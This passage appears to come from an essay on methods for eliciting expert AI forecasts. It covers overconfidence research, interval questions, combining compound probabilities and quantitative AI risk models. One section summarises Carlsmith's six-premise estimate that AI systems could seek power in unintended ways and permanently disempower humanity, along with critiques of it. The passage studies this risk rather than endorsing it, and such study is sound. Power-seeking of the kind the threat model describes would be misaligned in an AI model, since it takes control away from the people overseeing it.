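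Rewording an AI forecast as "in how many of 100 such cases" might make the question clearer, but the expert will probably give the same answer unless the new wording also brings different evidence to mind.

### Students' deadlines

Griffin and Buehler studied predictions that mattered more to the people making them. They looked at the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect one's own projects to finish sooner than they do. Students gave the probability that they would finish a single real project on time, or estimated how many of a set they would finish on time. When different students made the two kinds of prediction, the answers were similar and too optimistic. When the same students made both, their predictions for the set were more cautious but still too optimistic.

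Asking students only about a set evidently did not make them think about how often they had missed deadlines. Answering both questions made them more cautious, perhaps because judging single projects and then a total reminded them that some plans go wrong. They may also have assumed that a researcher who asks two similar questions wants two different answers. Kahneman and Tversky point out that asking the same person both versions of a question often reveals what the researcher is interested in, and lets the person notice and correct inconsistencies.

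In a survey that asks AI experts for both kinds of judgement, an expert who gives ten probabilities and then a count will probably give a lower count than one asked only for the count. The first expert's two answers still disagree with each other. But the expert may have formed the more cautious opinion only because the survey asked for both judgements, so the disagreement doesn't show that experts already hold a cautious opinion that ordinary surveys miss. A researcher could test this by asking some respondents for the count alone.

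The more cautious answer isn't necessarily more accurate. The students' predictions for sets of projects were too high, while counts in the quiz experiments were usually too low. The outside view also helps most when people have a record to consult. Students have one for deadlines, but AI experts often don't have one for their estimates.

### Randomly chosen questions and the hard-easy effect

People are more overconfident on hard questions than on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. According to the theory of probabilistic mental models, both overconfidence and the hard-easy effect should disappear if researchers draw questions at random from a subject that people know. The results from the city questions in Konstanz supported the prediction about overconfidence. So did a study by Juslin (1991), which found almost no overconfidence on randomly drawn questions from several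 subjects. Gigerenzer and colleagues learned about that study after finishing their own.

Gigerenzer and colleagues also found support in older experiments for their prediction about difficulty. In one by Keren, people had to identify letters after a short or a long look. They got 63.5% right with the short look and 77.2% with the long one, but were not reliably overconfident in either case. Ronis and Yates had found more overconfidence on quiz questions than on basketball games, even though the games were harder to predict. The theory's explanation is that quiz writers can pick questions that mislead people, which nobody can do with games that haven't been played yet.

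Brenner and colleagues cite evidence against both predictions. Griffin and Tversky drew pairs of American states at random and asked, for example, which had the larger population. On the population questions people were 75% confident and 68% right. They were overconfident about every attribute in the study, and more so about the harder ones. Juslin, Olsson and Björkman (1995) summarised about 25 sets of results, all from randomly drawn questions. Average confidence was close to average accuracy overall, but not at the extremes:

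| Accuracy | Sets of results | Average error in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 65% or less | 5 | 7 points too high |
| More than 78% | 4 | 5 points too low |

The hard-easy effect follows partly from the definition of overconfidence. Suppose that people's mean confidence *c* rises by only half a point for every point of accuracy *s*, for example because *c* = 35% + 0.5*s*. Then

overconfidence = *c* − *s* = 35% − 0.5*s*

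which is 5 points when accuracy is 60%, zero at 70% and −5 points at 80%. People do not need to reason worse about hard questions to show this pattern. Their confidence only has to change too little with difficulty.

Drawing questions at random seems to remove most of the overconfidence on average, so Gigerenzer is probably right that the way quiz writers choose questions causes some of it. But the theory also requires people to be well calibrated on both hard and easy questions, and random selection does not achieve this. Difficulty does not explain everything either. The questions about states' populations were only about 4 points harder than the first set of Konstanz city questions, yet people were overconfident by 7 points on the states and underconfident by 1 on the cities.

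It is also unclear what a random sample of questions would be. Brenner and colleagues make this objection about general knowledge, and it applies even more to AI, where nobody has a list of all the forecasts an expert might make. They suggest studying natural predictions, which no quiz writer selected, and note that researchers have found overconfidence in doctors' diagnoses of pneumonia and economists' forecasts of recession. Survey writers usually choose questions about AI because they are important and unsettled. Both sides would therefore expect experts to be overconfident about them, one because the questions were selected and the other because they are hard.

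### The dispute between Gigerenzer and Kahneman and Tversky

These experiments are part of a wider dispute about whether people reason better about frequencies than about single events. In his 1991 chapter, Gigerenzer argued that overconfidence and several other supposed errors disappear when researchers distinguish between the two. Kahneman and Tversky replied that judgements of frequency also contain large and systematic errors.

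One of their examples is about Linda, a fictional woman who studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice. Many people think she is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, which is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Fewer people make the mistake when asked how many women like Linda fit each description. Kahneman and Tversky asked about 1,000 such women, and 64% of the people who estimated both numbers gave consistent answers. But when separate groups each estimated only one of the numbers, the typical answer was between 13 and 20 for bank tellers and more than 50 for feminist bank tellers. Frequencies seem to help mainly when people can see that one group includes the other.

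Gigerenzer objected that nobody in the separate groups had contradicted themselves, since each person gave only one of the two estimates. Kahneman and Tversky had already answered this kind of objection by comparing such experiments to drug trials, which can show that one drug works better than another even though no patient takes both. Their answer seems right, although it has a limit. The experiment shows that people in general do not derive the two estimates from one consistent set of beliefs, but it can't show that any particular person is inconsistent. The same is true of an AI survey that asks one group of experts for probabilities and another for a count.

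There was less disagreement about the gap itself. Kahneman and Tversky said they would have expected it, because people take an inside view of single answers and an outside view of their total. In the 1970s, they had similarly found that people could remain confident in single predictions of success at an officer training school despite knowing that such predictions were often wrong. They thought the remaining dispute was about whether people's probabilities ought to be calibrated.

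Gigerenzer replied that he had never claimed that all judgements of frequency were accurate, and that his theory specified when they would not be. The original paper supports him, since it states that counts can be wrong for the same reasons as ratings. The chapter was less careful, and readers could easily take it to mean that asking about frequencies cures overconfidence. He also objected, fairly, that the inside and outside views could not explain when a question about frequencies would change people's answers. But his own theory has run into contrary evidence partly because it makes more definite predictions, such as the one about hard and easy questions.

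### Overestimating a score and being too sure of an answer

Some of the confusion arises because "overconfidence" can mean different errors. In *The Trouble with Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy (2008) distinguish overestimation, which is thinking one did better than one did, from overprecision, which is being too sure that one's beliefs are correct. They point out that confidence ratings of single answers can't separate the two. If a student is 90% confident in each of a group of answers and only 70% of them are right, the student has both overestimated their performance and been too sure of what they know.

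A researcher can measure overestimation from a person's count alone, but to measure overprecision, they also have to ask how sure the person is of the count. Suppose a student guesses that they got 30 out of 50 questions right and is almost certain that the number is between 28 and 32, but actually got 40. The student has underestimated their score and is overprecise. Another student guesses 40 and thinks that anything from 30 to 46 is possible, but actually got 33. This student has overestimated their score, but their range was wide enough to include it.

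In the first Konstanz experiment, the students were overconfident about single answers to the general-knowledge questions but did not, as a group, overestimate their scores. The experimenters did not ask how sure the students were of their counts, so we cannot tell whether the counts were overprecise. Likewise, an AI expert who says that six of ten forecasts will come true might be nearly certain of six or might think that anything from two to nine is possible.

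## How should experts be asked for ranges and for confidence in them?

Many questions about AI have numerical answers, such as how much companies will spend on computer chips in 2030. A best guess means little without some idea of how far off it might be, so researchers often ask for a range as well. People, including experts, tend to give ranges that are much too narrow. The most promising remedy is to let experts choose their own range and then ask how sure they are that it contains the true value. This seems to reduce the problem but doesn't remove it.

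### Ranges and hit rates

In an interval question, the researcher names a probability, such as 80%, and the expert gives the lower and upper limits of a range that they think has that chance of containing the true value. For an 80% range, the expert usually leaves a 10% chance that the true value is below the range and a 10% chance that it is above. About eight of ten such ranges should contain the true value. The share that do is the hit rate, and overconfidence for these questions is the probability the researcher asked for minus the hit rate.

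As with forecasts, ten ranges are too few to judge an expert by. If the ranges are independent, a perfectly calibrated expert's hit rate on ten 80% ranges has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 10), or about 13 points. With 100 ranges, it is 4 points. A researcher needs about 100 ranges before a hit rate of 70% is much evidence of miscalibration.

An expert can also reach the right hit rate with worthless ranges. *The case for overconfidence is overstated*, an essay co-written by Matthew Mandelkern, prompted an online discussion of this problem. Someone rewarded for a 90% hit rate on ten questions could give nine ranges from zero to infinity and one absurd range that is certain to miss. Rewarding narrow ranges as well would discourage this, but then the researcher has to decide how much narrowness should count. For an 80% range, there is an exact answer:

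penalty = width of the range + 10 × distance by which the true value falls outside it

Raising the lower limit by one unit narrows the range by one unit, but adds a penalty of ten units if the true value is below the limit. This is worth doing only while the chance of that is less than one in ten, so the best lower limit has a 10% chance of being too high. By the same reasoning, the best upper limit has a 10% chance of being too low. Nobody can apply the penalty until the true value is known, which for many AI forecasts is years away.

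### Most ranges are too narrow

Welsh and Begg (2018) report in *More-or-less elicitation (MOLE)* that 80% ranges typically contain the true value less than half the time. Researchers have found this with experts and novices in various fields, and in the oil industry's own predictions. Simply telling people about the problem, or urging them to widen their ranges, does little good.

Knowing more about a subject doesn't necessarily make people less overconfident. When IT professionals and students at the University of California, San Diego gave 90% ranges for questions about the IT industry and the university, the experts and novices were about equally overconfident. The midpoints of the experts' ranges were closer to the truth, which raised their hit rate, but their ranges were narrower, which lowered it. *True Overconfidence in Interval Estimates* reports overconfidence in a study of students,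 professional traders and investment bankers, some of whom were consistently more overconfident than others.

Welsh and Begg suggest that oil exploration doesn't give people the regular decisions and feedback they need to develop reliable intuitions. Long-range AI forecasting has the same problem, so there is little reason to expect AI experts to do better than other experts.

Mandelkern and his co-author think people give narrow ranges because wide ones are uninformative. A dinner guest who says "between 5 and 8" is more likely to be right than one who says "around 5:30", but is much less helpful to the host. In experiments, people may give the sort of range they would give in conversation, whatever percentage the researcher asks for. Their essay cites a study in which people's 99% ranges did not differ significantly in width from their 75% ranges, which is hard to explain if people are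 thinking about probabilities.

If people's ranges depend so little on the percentage requested, they should be better calibrated at some percentages than at others. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2020) reports that Budescu and Du (2007) found 90% ranges too narrow, 70% ranges about right and 50% ranges too wide. A survey could therefore ask for 70% ranges, but it would be rash to assume that 70% is also the right level for AI experts.

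*Wide of the Mark* reports that when people judged chance events with known probabilities, they described too wide a spread of outcomes. This suggests that people don't always underestimate how much outcomes vary. But someone who knows the probabilities also knows the middle of the distribution. People answering factual questions or forecasting AI can be badly wrong about the middle, and their ranges need to allow for that.

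### Asking people how many of their ranges are right

If people don't really believe that their 90% ranges are 90% certain, asking about the whole set of ranges, as the quiz experiments did with sets of answers, should reveal it. Cesarini, Sandewall and Johannesson (2006), in *Confidence interval estimation tasks and the economics of overconfidence*, examined several changes to the usual task, including questions about frequencies, questions about peers' performance, and payment. In the 2003 working paper, Cesarini and colleagues report that frequencies and payment together reduced measured overconfidence by about 65%, but this doesn't show how much the frequency question contributed by itself. They conclude that much of the overconfidence in people's ranges comes from the format of the question.

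*The case for overconfidence is overstated* gives a figure from what may be the same research, although it doesn't name the researchers. People gave ten 90% ranges and then estimated how many were correct. Their average answer was six.

The gap between the requested confidence and the count is therefore 30 points, compared with 16 to 20 points in the two-choice quizzes. It also seems clearer here that the count is the more accurate figure. The essay puts the usual hit rate of 90% ranges at 40–60%. If these people did about as well, their count was too high by no more than 20 points, while the 90% figure was too high by at least 30. With a hit rate of 45%, using the count instead of the 90% figure would cut measured overconfidence from 45 points to 15. That is a two-thirds reduction, close to the one Cesarini and colleagues report.

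But the two kinds of experiment differ in who chooses the confidence level. In a quiz, people rate their own confidence, so a low estimate of how many answers they got right conflicts with their ratings. In an interval question, the researcher chooses the 90%. Someone who says that six of their ten ranges are right may never have believed that each one had a 90% chance of being right. They may have been unable or unwilling to give ranges that wide. Their count is then better evidence of what they believe than the percentage in the question.

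Asking people to judge their ranges doesn't fully correct overconfidence. Welsh and Begg cite evidence that people judge ranges better than they produce them, but are still somewhat overconfident. They also cite an experiment by Ferretti and colleagues (2016) in which people produced a range and then judged it, with limited benefit.

It is still worth asking experts how many of their ranges they expect to contain the true value, because this takes only a few seconds. If an AI expert gives ten 80% ranges and expects six to contain the true value, a researcher shouldn't report them as 80% ranges. But that count doesn't show which ranges are too narrow, so the researcher also needs the expert's confidence in each one.

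### The four-step question

Speirs‐Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, developed a question that asks for this confidence directly. The expert gives:

1. the lowest realistic value;
2. the highest realistic value;
3. a best guess;
4. their confidence that the true value lies between the two limits.

In the older three-point question, the expert also gives two limits and a best guess, but the confidence is fixed in advance, for example at 80%. In the four-step question, the expert chooses a range that seems realistic and then decides how likely it is to contain the true value. Teigen and Jørgensen had already compared the two approaches in *When 90% Confidence Intervals Are Only 50% Certain* (2005) and found that choosing the range first was easier. Mandel and colleagues report that people in that study were less overconfident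 when they could assign their own confidence to a range.

Unlike most of the quiz research, the four-step experiments used experts answering questions in or near their own fields. In two of the three studies, with 21 and 24 participants, epidemiologists and public health experts predicted rates of infectious diseases. In the third, 34 ecologists and biologists predicted populations of marine invertebrates. Across all three studies, Speirs‐Bridge and colleagues found a hit rate of 68.1% for 80% ranges, which is an overconfidence of 11.9 points (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 20.3).

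That is much better than the hit rates below 50% that Welsh and Begg describe as typical, but those came from other people answering other questions, some of which may have been harder. The second and third studies compared the two formats directly, and the four-step question reduced overconfidence by 0.61 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.04 to 1.18), so the true benefit could be anything from almost nothing to very large. The experts were still overconfident, since even the most favourable end of the interval for overconfidence implies a hit rate of only 76.5%.

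The order of the steps probably matters less than the freedom to choose a confidence level. One argument for asking about the limits first is that people who start with a best guess may stay too close to it. Mandel and colleagues tested this with online panels of Canadian and American adults, who answered questions such as what percentage of an adult's bones are in the head. Some gave their best guess first and others last. The order had no significant effect on the calibration of the ranges, or on the accuracy of the best guesses in eight of nine tests. The result may not apply to experts, since the participants were members of the public, but there is no strong reason to require one order in a survey.

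In Burgman (2026), experts give their initial estimates by answering the four-step question, then discuss their differences as a group. An ordinary survey can use the question without the discussion.

### Converting ranges to the same confidence level

In the four-step question, experts choose their own confidence levels, so their ranges are not directly comparable. One may have given a 60% range and another a 90% range. To get 80% ranges from both, a researcher has to widen the first and narrow the second.

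The simplest method is to stretch each side of the range in proportion. If *L* is the lower limit, *U* the upper limit, *B* the best guess and *C* the stated confidence, then the new limits are

lower limit = *B* − (*B* − *L*) × 80% / *C*

upper limit = *B* + (*U* − *B*) × 80% / *C*

Suppose an expert in a survey estimates how many AI incidents a public database will record in 2028. The expert gives 200 as the lowest realistic value, 900 as the highest and 400 as the best guess, and is 60% confident that the true number falls in that range. Stretching this to an 80% range means multiplying the distance from the best guess to each limit by 80/60, or about 1.33. The lower limit becomes 400 − 200 × 1.33, or about 133, and the upper limit becomes 400 + 500 × 1.33, or about 1,067.

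This is easy to compute, but it assumes that probability grows in proportion to width. In a bell-shaped normal distribution, values become less likely further from the middle, so the range has to grow by a factor of 1.52 to go from the central 60% to the central 80%. Stretching each side of the expert's range by this factor gives a wider result. The expert's lowest value is half the best guess, and the highest is 2.25 times the best guess. A researcher might instead raise both of these ratios to the power of 1.52, which gives a range that can never fall below zero.

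| Method | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's own 60% range | 200 | 900 |
| Stretched in proportion | 133 | 1,067 |
| Stretched as a normal distribution | 95 | 1,161 |
| Stretched as ratios | 139 | 1,375 |

The expert gave only three numbers and a percentage, which isn't enough to tell which method is right. The methods' upper limits differ by about 300 incidents, so the choice of method could change a survey's conclusions, particularly about extreme outcomes. Researchers should publish the original answers and say how they converted them. It is also safer to convert to a confidence level close to the one most experts chose, because every method becomes less reliable the further it stretches a range.

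Converting an expert's 60% range to an 80% range does not correct for overconfidence. If the expert's 60% ranges contain the true value only 45% of the time, the converted range will probably be too narrow as well.

### Asking for each limit separately

Another way to improve ranges is to ask for each end separately. The expert first names a value that the true figure has a 90% chance of exceeding, then one it has a 90% chance of falling below. This leaves a 10% chance at each end, so the two answers make an 80% range.

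Soll and Klayman (2004) asked people questions such as the year of the first hot air balloon flight. According to Mandel and colleagues, people were more overconfident when they gave a single 80% range than when they gave the two limits as separate estimates. Soll and Klayman's explanation is that people who have to consider each limit by itself search their memories twice, and so find more varied evidence. Similarly, when Teigen and Jørgensen asked one group for both limits and two other groups for one limit each, the limits from the separate groups were further apart.

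How much this helps is less clear. Mandelkern and his co-author cite a comparison in which 80% ranges contained the true value 39% of the time when people gave the whole range at once and 57% of the time when they gave the limits separately. That is a large improvement, but it still leaves 23 points of overconfidence. Hu and Simmons (2022), in *Does Constructing A Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, describe the effect Soll and Klayman found as slight.

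Some of the overconfidence may come from random variation in how wide people make their ranges. But Soll and Klayman concluded that the main cause was that people systematically made their ranges too narrow for the accuracy of their information, sometimes only 40% as wide as they should have been. They asked general-knowledge questions, so their results don't show how much separate limits would help experts in their own field. Still, asking for the limits separately adds almost no work, and experts answering the four-step question already give them one at a time.

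Welsh and Begg's method produces a range without asking the expert for its limits. Their computer program starts with a range that is much too wide and repeatedly shows the expert two values from it. The expert says which is closer to the true value and how confident they are. If the expert is certain that the true value is closer to 300 than to 700, the program can discard everything above 500. Welsh and Begg compared this with eight methods of direct estimation in four experiments, and found much less overconfidence and more accurate best guesses. These results are encouraging, but they come from the method's inventors. The method also requires many answers for each quantity, so a survey with dozens of AI questions could probably use it for only a few of them.

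### Spreading probability over bins

A researcher can also divide the possible answers into intervals, or bins, and ask the expert how likely each one is. In an example from Hu and Simmons, someone estimating a percentage assigns 8% to the bin from 41 to 50, 23% to 51–60, 48% to 61–70 and 21% to 71–80. To find a 90% range, the researcher cuts off the lowest 5% and the highest 5% of the probability. If the probability is spread evenly within each bin, the range runs from about 46 to 78.

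Haran, Moore and Morewedge (*A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, 2010) found in three experiments that this method significantly reduced overconfidence. They argued that it works because it forces people to consider every possible outcome. The 90% ranges calculated from the bins were wider than the ranges people gave directly, and more likely to contain the true value.

Hu and Simmons pointed out a flaw in this comparison. People who see a row of bins may feel that they should put some probability in each one, even if they think some of the values are impossible. Suppose someone is certain that a percentage lies between 51 and 80, but still gives 2% to each of the seven other ten-point bins. Five of these are below 51, so the lowest 5% of the probability ends halfway through the third bin. The calculated 90% range therefore starts at about 25, even though the person is certain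 that the value is at least 51.

To avoid this, Hu and Simmons had everyone make a prediction, asked only some of them to fill in bins, and then measured everyone's confidence in the prediction in the same way. In one study, 583 American football fans recruited online predicted how many points a team would score. They rated their confidence that their prediction was within five points of the actual score and estimated the probability that it was. They could also bet a 20-cent bonus on being that close, doubling it if they were right and losing it if they were wrong.

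In ten preregistered experiments, filling in bins usually made people more confident and sometimes had no effect. Hu and Simmons had expected it to make people less confident. The increase occurred whether people filled in the bins before or after making their best guess, and several attempts to lower their confidence failed or backfired. Hu and Simmons conclude that distributing probability over outcomes tends to reinforce what people already believe.

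This is strong evidence that bins don't make people more cautious about their best guesses. It doesn't show that ranges calculated from bins contain the true value less often, because Hu and Simmons deliberately measured confidence in other ways. Such ranges might contain it more often, because people put token probabilities in unlikely bins. That could help a researcher who only needs wide enough ranges, but it would be a mistake to treat the small probabilities in the outer bins as considered opinions. AI surveys are often most interested in those probabilities, since the outer bins may contain the most extreme outcomes.

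The football study also raises doubts about whether the width of any kind of range reflects how unsure someone is. If it does, people with wider ranges should be less willing to bet on their predictions. But the correlation between width and betting was only −0.05 for ranges given directly and −0.11 for ranges calculated from bins. Confidence ratings and probability estimates both had a correlation of 0.28 with betting. All these correlations are weak, and the participants were football fans risking 20 cents, not experts in their own field. Still, the results suggest that researchers should ask experts how confident they are rather than infer it from the width of a range. A survey that uses bins should probably ask about confidence first, since filling in the bins may raise it.

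## How does the chance of a compound AI outcome follow from its parts?

The chances of the parts limit the chance of a compound outcome but usually don't determine it. If ten forecasts each have an 80% chance of coming true, the expected number that come true is eight, whether or not the forecasts are related. But the chance that all ten come true can be anywhere from zero to 80%, depending on how they are related. Full automation of labour, a milestone in the AI Impacts surveys of AI researchers, is a compound outcome because it requires every occupation to be automatable. An expert could therefore give an excellent probability for each occupation without having said how likely full automation is.

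### All of these, or at least one of these

The chance that two events both happen is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given that A happens)

The chance that several events all happen is always the product of their probabilities, where each probability is estimated given that all the earlier events happen. If the events are independent, whether some happen doesn't change the chances of the others, so their ordinary probabilities can be multiplied. For example, ten independent forecasts at 80% all come true with probability 0.8¹⁰, or 10.7%.

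When nothing is known about the links, there are still limits:

1 − (sum of the chances of failure) ≤ P(all happen) ≤ smallest single probability

The upper limit holds because all the events can't happen together more often than the least likely one happens. The lower limit is the case in which no two forecasts fail together, so the failures prevent the compound outcome as often as possible. If this calculation gives a number below zero, as it does for ten forecasts that each have a 20% chance of failing, the limit is zero. For example, an expert might be certain that exactly two of the ten will fail but have no idea which two. Each forecast then has an 80% chance of coming true, but the chance that all ten do is zero.

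At least one of several events happens unless they all fail. For independent events, this gives

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*ₙ)

Suppose there are five pathways to an AI disaster, each with a 4% chance. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.96⁵, or 18.5%, if the pathways are independent. Without that assumption, the limits are

largest single probability ≤ P(at least one) ≤ sum of the probabilities

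When five disasters each have a 4% chance of happening, the chance that at least one happens is 4% if all five would happen in exactly the same circumstances, and 20% if no two can happen together.

### How links change the spread

Correlation measures how closely two events go together. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always happen or fail together. For *n* forecasts with the same probability *p* and the same correlation *r* between every pair, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the number that come true is

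variance = *n* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*]

A single forecast at 80% has a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the number that come true out of ten independent forecasts has a variance of 1.6 and a standard deviation of 1.26. If every pair has a correlation of 0.3, each of the 45 pairs adds 2 × 0.3 × 0.16 to the variance, which raises it to 5.92 and the standard deviation to 2.43. The expected number is eight in both cases, but the correlation makes totals of five or ten much less surprising.

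The chance that all ten come true depends on more than the correlation. One way to get a correlation of 0.3 is a 30% chance that the forecasts all come true or all fail together and a 70% chance that they are independent. The chance of all ten is then 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 10.7%, or about 32%. Another way is for all ten to share one unknown success rate. If that rate follows a beta distribution, a common choice for uncertain probabilities, the chance of all ten is about 40%.

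The table applies the simpler of these models, in which events may stand or fall together, to both examples.

| Compound outcome | Independent | Correlation of 0.3 | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten forecasts at 80% come true | 10.7% | 32% | 0–80% |
| At least one of five disasters at 4% happens | 18.5% | 14% | 4–20% |

The links make it more likely that all ten forecasts come true, but less likely that at least one disaster happens, because the disasters tend to happen together. Assuming independence is therefore cautious for a list of unlikely disasters, since it gives a figure close to the maximum, but it can understate the chance of a disaster that requires several steps, because the steps may well have a common cause.

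An expert who gives each of ten forecasts an 80% chance can consistently say there is a 50% chance that all ten will come true. Any answer up to 80% would be consistent, but the expected number of correct forecasts must be eight, so asking about the compound outcome is a much weaker test of consistency than asking for the expected count. However, we can learn from the compound answer how closely the expert thinks the forecasts are linked, which we can't learn from the ten probabilities alone.

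People tend to overestimate the chance that all of several events will happen and underestimate the chance that at least one will, according to a 1974 passage by Kahneman quoted on the website Farnam Street. He attributes this to people starting from the probability of a single event and not adjusting it enough. Someone who gives each of ten forecasts an 80% chance might come down only to 40% for all ten. That would clearly be a mistake for independent gambles, but for AI forecasts it could be either the same mistake or a reasonable belief that the forecasts are linked. A researcher can't tell which without asking for the expert's reasons.

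### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known attempt to build an AI risk estimate from its parts is Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He estimated the chance that, by 2070, AI systems would seek power in unintended ways and cause an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He divided the argument into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones were true.

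| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand the value of power | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build such systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
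| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do great damage (more than $1 trillion) | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Because the probabilities are conditional, they can be multiplied even if the premises aren't independent. Carlsmith reported the result as about 5%. He called his numbers unstable and subjective, and said he gave them mainly to make disagreements easier to discuss.

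In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Modest changes to several premises could produce this increase. For example, raising 65% to 75%, 80% to 92% and 40% to 46% wherever they appear in the table gives 10.4%. Few people could defend the difference between 40% and 46% for a claim about AI decades from now, so an estimate of this kind is uncertain by at least a factor of two, even if the argument has the right structure.

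### Do long chains give answers that are too low?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, has called this way of estimating the "multiple stage fallacy". He objects that you can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps, giving each step a moderate probability and multiplying the probabilities. Carlsmith discusses the objection and distinguishes several problems.

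One problem is that people may not fully imagine that the earlier steps have happened when they estimate the later ones. Suppose an expert thinks two worlds are equally likely: a dangerous one, where each of six steps has a 90% chance, and a safe one, where each has a 10% chance. Before any step happens, each has a 50% chance. If the first happens, the world is probably the dangerous one, and the chance of the second rises to 82%. If the second happens too, the chance of the third is 89%, and the chances of the later ones are close to 90%. The chance of all six is about 27%, but an expert who said 50% at each step would get about 1.6%.

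People are also reluctant to give probabilities close to 100%. If an expert never goes above 90%, the combined probability of ten steps can't exceed 35%, and that of twenty steps can't exceed about 12%, even if the outcome is almost certain. The result then depends on how many steps the analyst lists.

Finally, the outcome might happen even if one of the premises is false. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith agrees that this makes his figure a lower bound. But he thinks his premises cover most of what worries him, and says he would be much less worried if he learned that one of them was false.

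In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares agreed that the risk was at least 5% but thought that figure "much too low". His own estimate was above 77%. He used fewer steps, but that can't explain most of the difference, and he evidently also disagreed with Carlsmith about the world. Carlsmith gave only 65% to his first premise, that the relevant systems would be possible by 2070, so his product could not have been higher than 65% however he had grouped the other five.

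Another criticism is that the calculation should multiply the conditions for survival rather than the steps to catastrophe, because a good outcome also requires many things to go right. If survival depended on five independent conditions, each with an 80% chance, the chance of survival would be 33% and the chance of catastrophe 67%. Multiplying probabilities can't settle which of the two calculations is right. That depends on how AI development works, for instance on whether society can notice and correct one failure before the next, or whether a single failure is enough to cause catastrophe.

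Carlsmith answers the general objection by arguing that the alternatives have their own problems. Compressing an argument into one or two premises, or guessing the final probability directly, can hide how many things have to happen. He repeats this point in the online discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. He also notes that a bias in one method doesn't show that another method is better, and that some outcomes do require many conditions. This seems right, particularly since Kahneman's passage suggests that people who directly judge the chance of several conditions all holding will err in the opposite direction.

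To reduce the effect of the number of steps, Carlsmith added an appendix with shorter versions of the argument, including some about things going well, and tried to make his probabilities consistent across all of them. This is a sensible precaution, but he adjusted the versions to fit each other, so their agreement is not independent evidence for the figure. A better test would be to give the long version to some experts and the short version to others.

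### Do long lists give answers that are too high?

While dividing an outcome into more steps tends to lower its estimated probability, dividing it into more pathways tends to raise it. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed support theory in 1994 to explain this. According to the theory, people judge descriptions of events, and a description has more or less "support" depending on how much evidence it brings to mind. The judged probability of A as against B is

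P(A rather than B) = support for A / (support for A + support for B)

People usually judge a general description such as "natural causes" to be less likely than "heart disease, cancer or some other natural cause", although the two mean the same thing. In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, people put the chance that a randomly chosen death was from natural causes at 58% on average. Others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their average estimates of 22%, 18% and 33% add up to 73%.

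The same thing could easily happen in an AI survey. Suppose experts give 4% to each of five pathways to disaster, and a researcher then splits every pathway in two. If the pathways don't overlap, the halves should average 2%. But people reluctant to give very small probabilities might say 3%, and ten independent pathways at 3% give a total risk of 26%, compared with 18.5% for the original five at 4%. As with long chains, people avoid the extremes of the scale, and the analyst's arithmetic then magnifies the effect.

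A longer list may be more accurate than a shorter one, because it may remind experts of real dangers they had forgotten. In the example about deaths, the higher figure was closer to the truth, because the great majority of deaths are from natural causes. But more detail can't make every answer more accurate by raising it, since the probabilities of all possible outcomes have to add up to 100%. A survey that lists ten ways for AI to cause a disaster but only one way for things to go well will probably inflate the total for disaster. Describing good and bad outcomes in similar detail should reduce this problem. Asking experts for the total directly, and letting them reconcile it with the sum of their separate estimates, should also help.

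A researcher could therefore get a low estimate of AI risk by asking about a long chain of steps that must all happen, or a high one by asking about a long list of ways the outcome could happen, without changing anyone's opinion about AI. Reports of compound estimates should at least include the parts and the rule for combining them, so that readers can see how much the estimate depends on that structure.

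### How recent AI studies divide up risk

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a more systematic way to do this. They work at SaferAI, an organisation that studies how to manage AI risks, and tested their method mainly on cyber attacks. For each type of attack, they estimate

harm per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

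The model then divides the chance of success into steps. An attacker may have to get into a computer system and also run malicious code on it, so the model multiplies the probabilities. If there are several ways in and the attacker can try them all, the model calculates the chance that at least one works. If choosing one method rules out the others, neither rule applies. Two methods with success rates of 50% and 30% give a 65% chance of success if the attacker can try both independently, but 40% if the attacker must pick one and is equally likely to pick either.

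The method estimates risk first without AI and then with it. Experts look at a task from a standard test of AI systems and judge how likely each step of the attack would be if attackers had a system that could do that task but nothing harder. They answer using the four-step question, and a computer then draws values from their ranges many times to get a distribution for the total harm. Each draw takes all its values from one expert, so the model never combines one expert's view of the first step with another's view of the second. Anyone who pools such estimates has to decide whether to average experts before or after multiplying.

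Murray and colleagues assume that alternative paths to success are independent, except that they count any step the paths share only once. Suppose an attacker has two possible paths, and both require access to a system. The attacker has a 50% chance of getting access, and each path then has a 40% chance of working. Each path has a 20% chance overall, so treating them as fully independent gives a 36% chance that at least one succeeds. That is too high, because both paths fail if the attacker never gets access. Counting the access step once gives 50% × (1 − 0.6²), or 32%.

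They acknowledge leaving out some other links, such as the one between the number of attackers and the chance of success. More people may attempt an attack if it is likely to work. For example, there might be two equally likely futures, one with 10 attackers who each have a 10% chance of success and one with 50 attackers who each have a 50% chance. The expected number of successes is 1 in the first future and 25 in the second, so the average is 13. Multiplying the average number of attackers by the average chance gives 30 × 30%, or 9. Links between quantities can change the average of their product, though not of their sum, and most risk models contain products.

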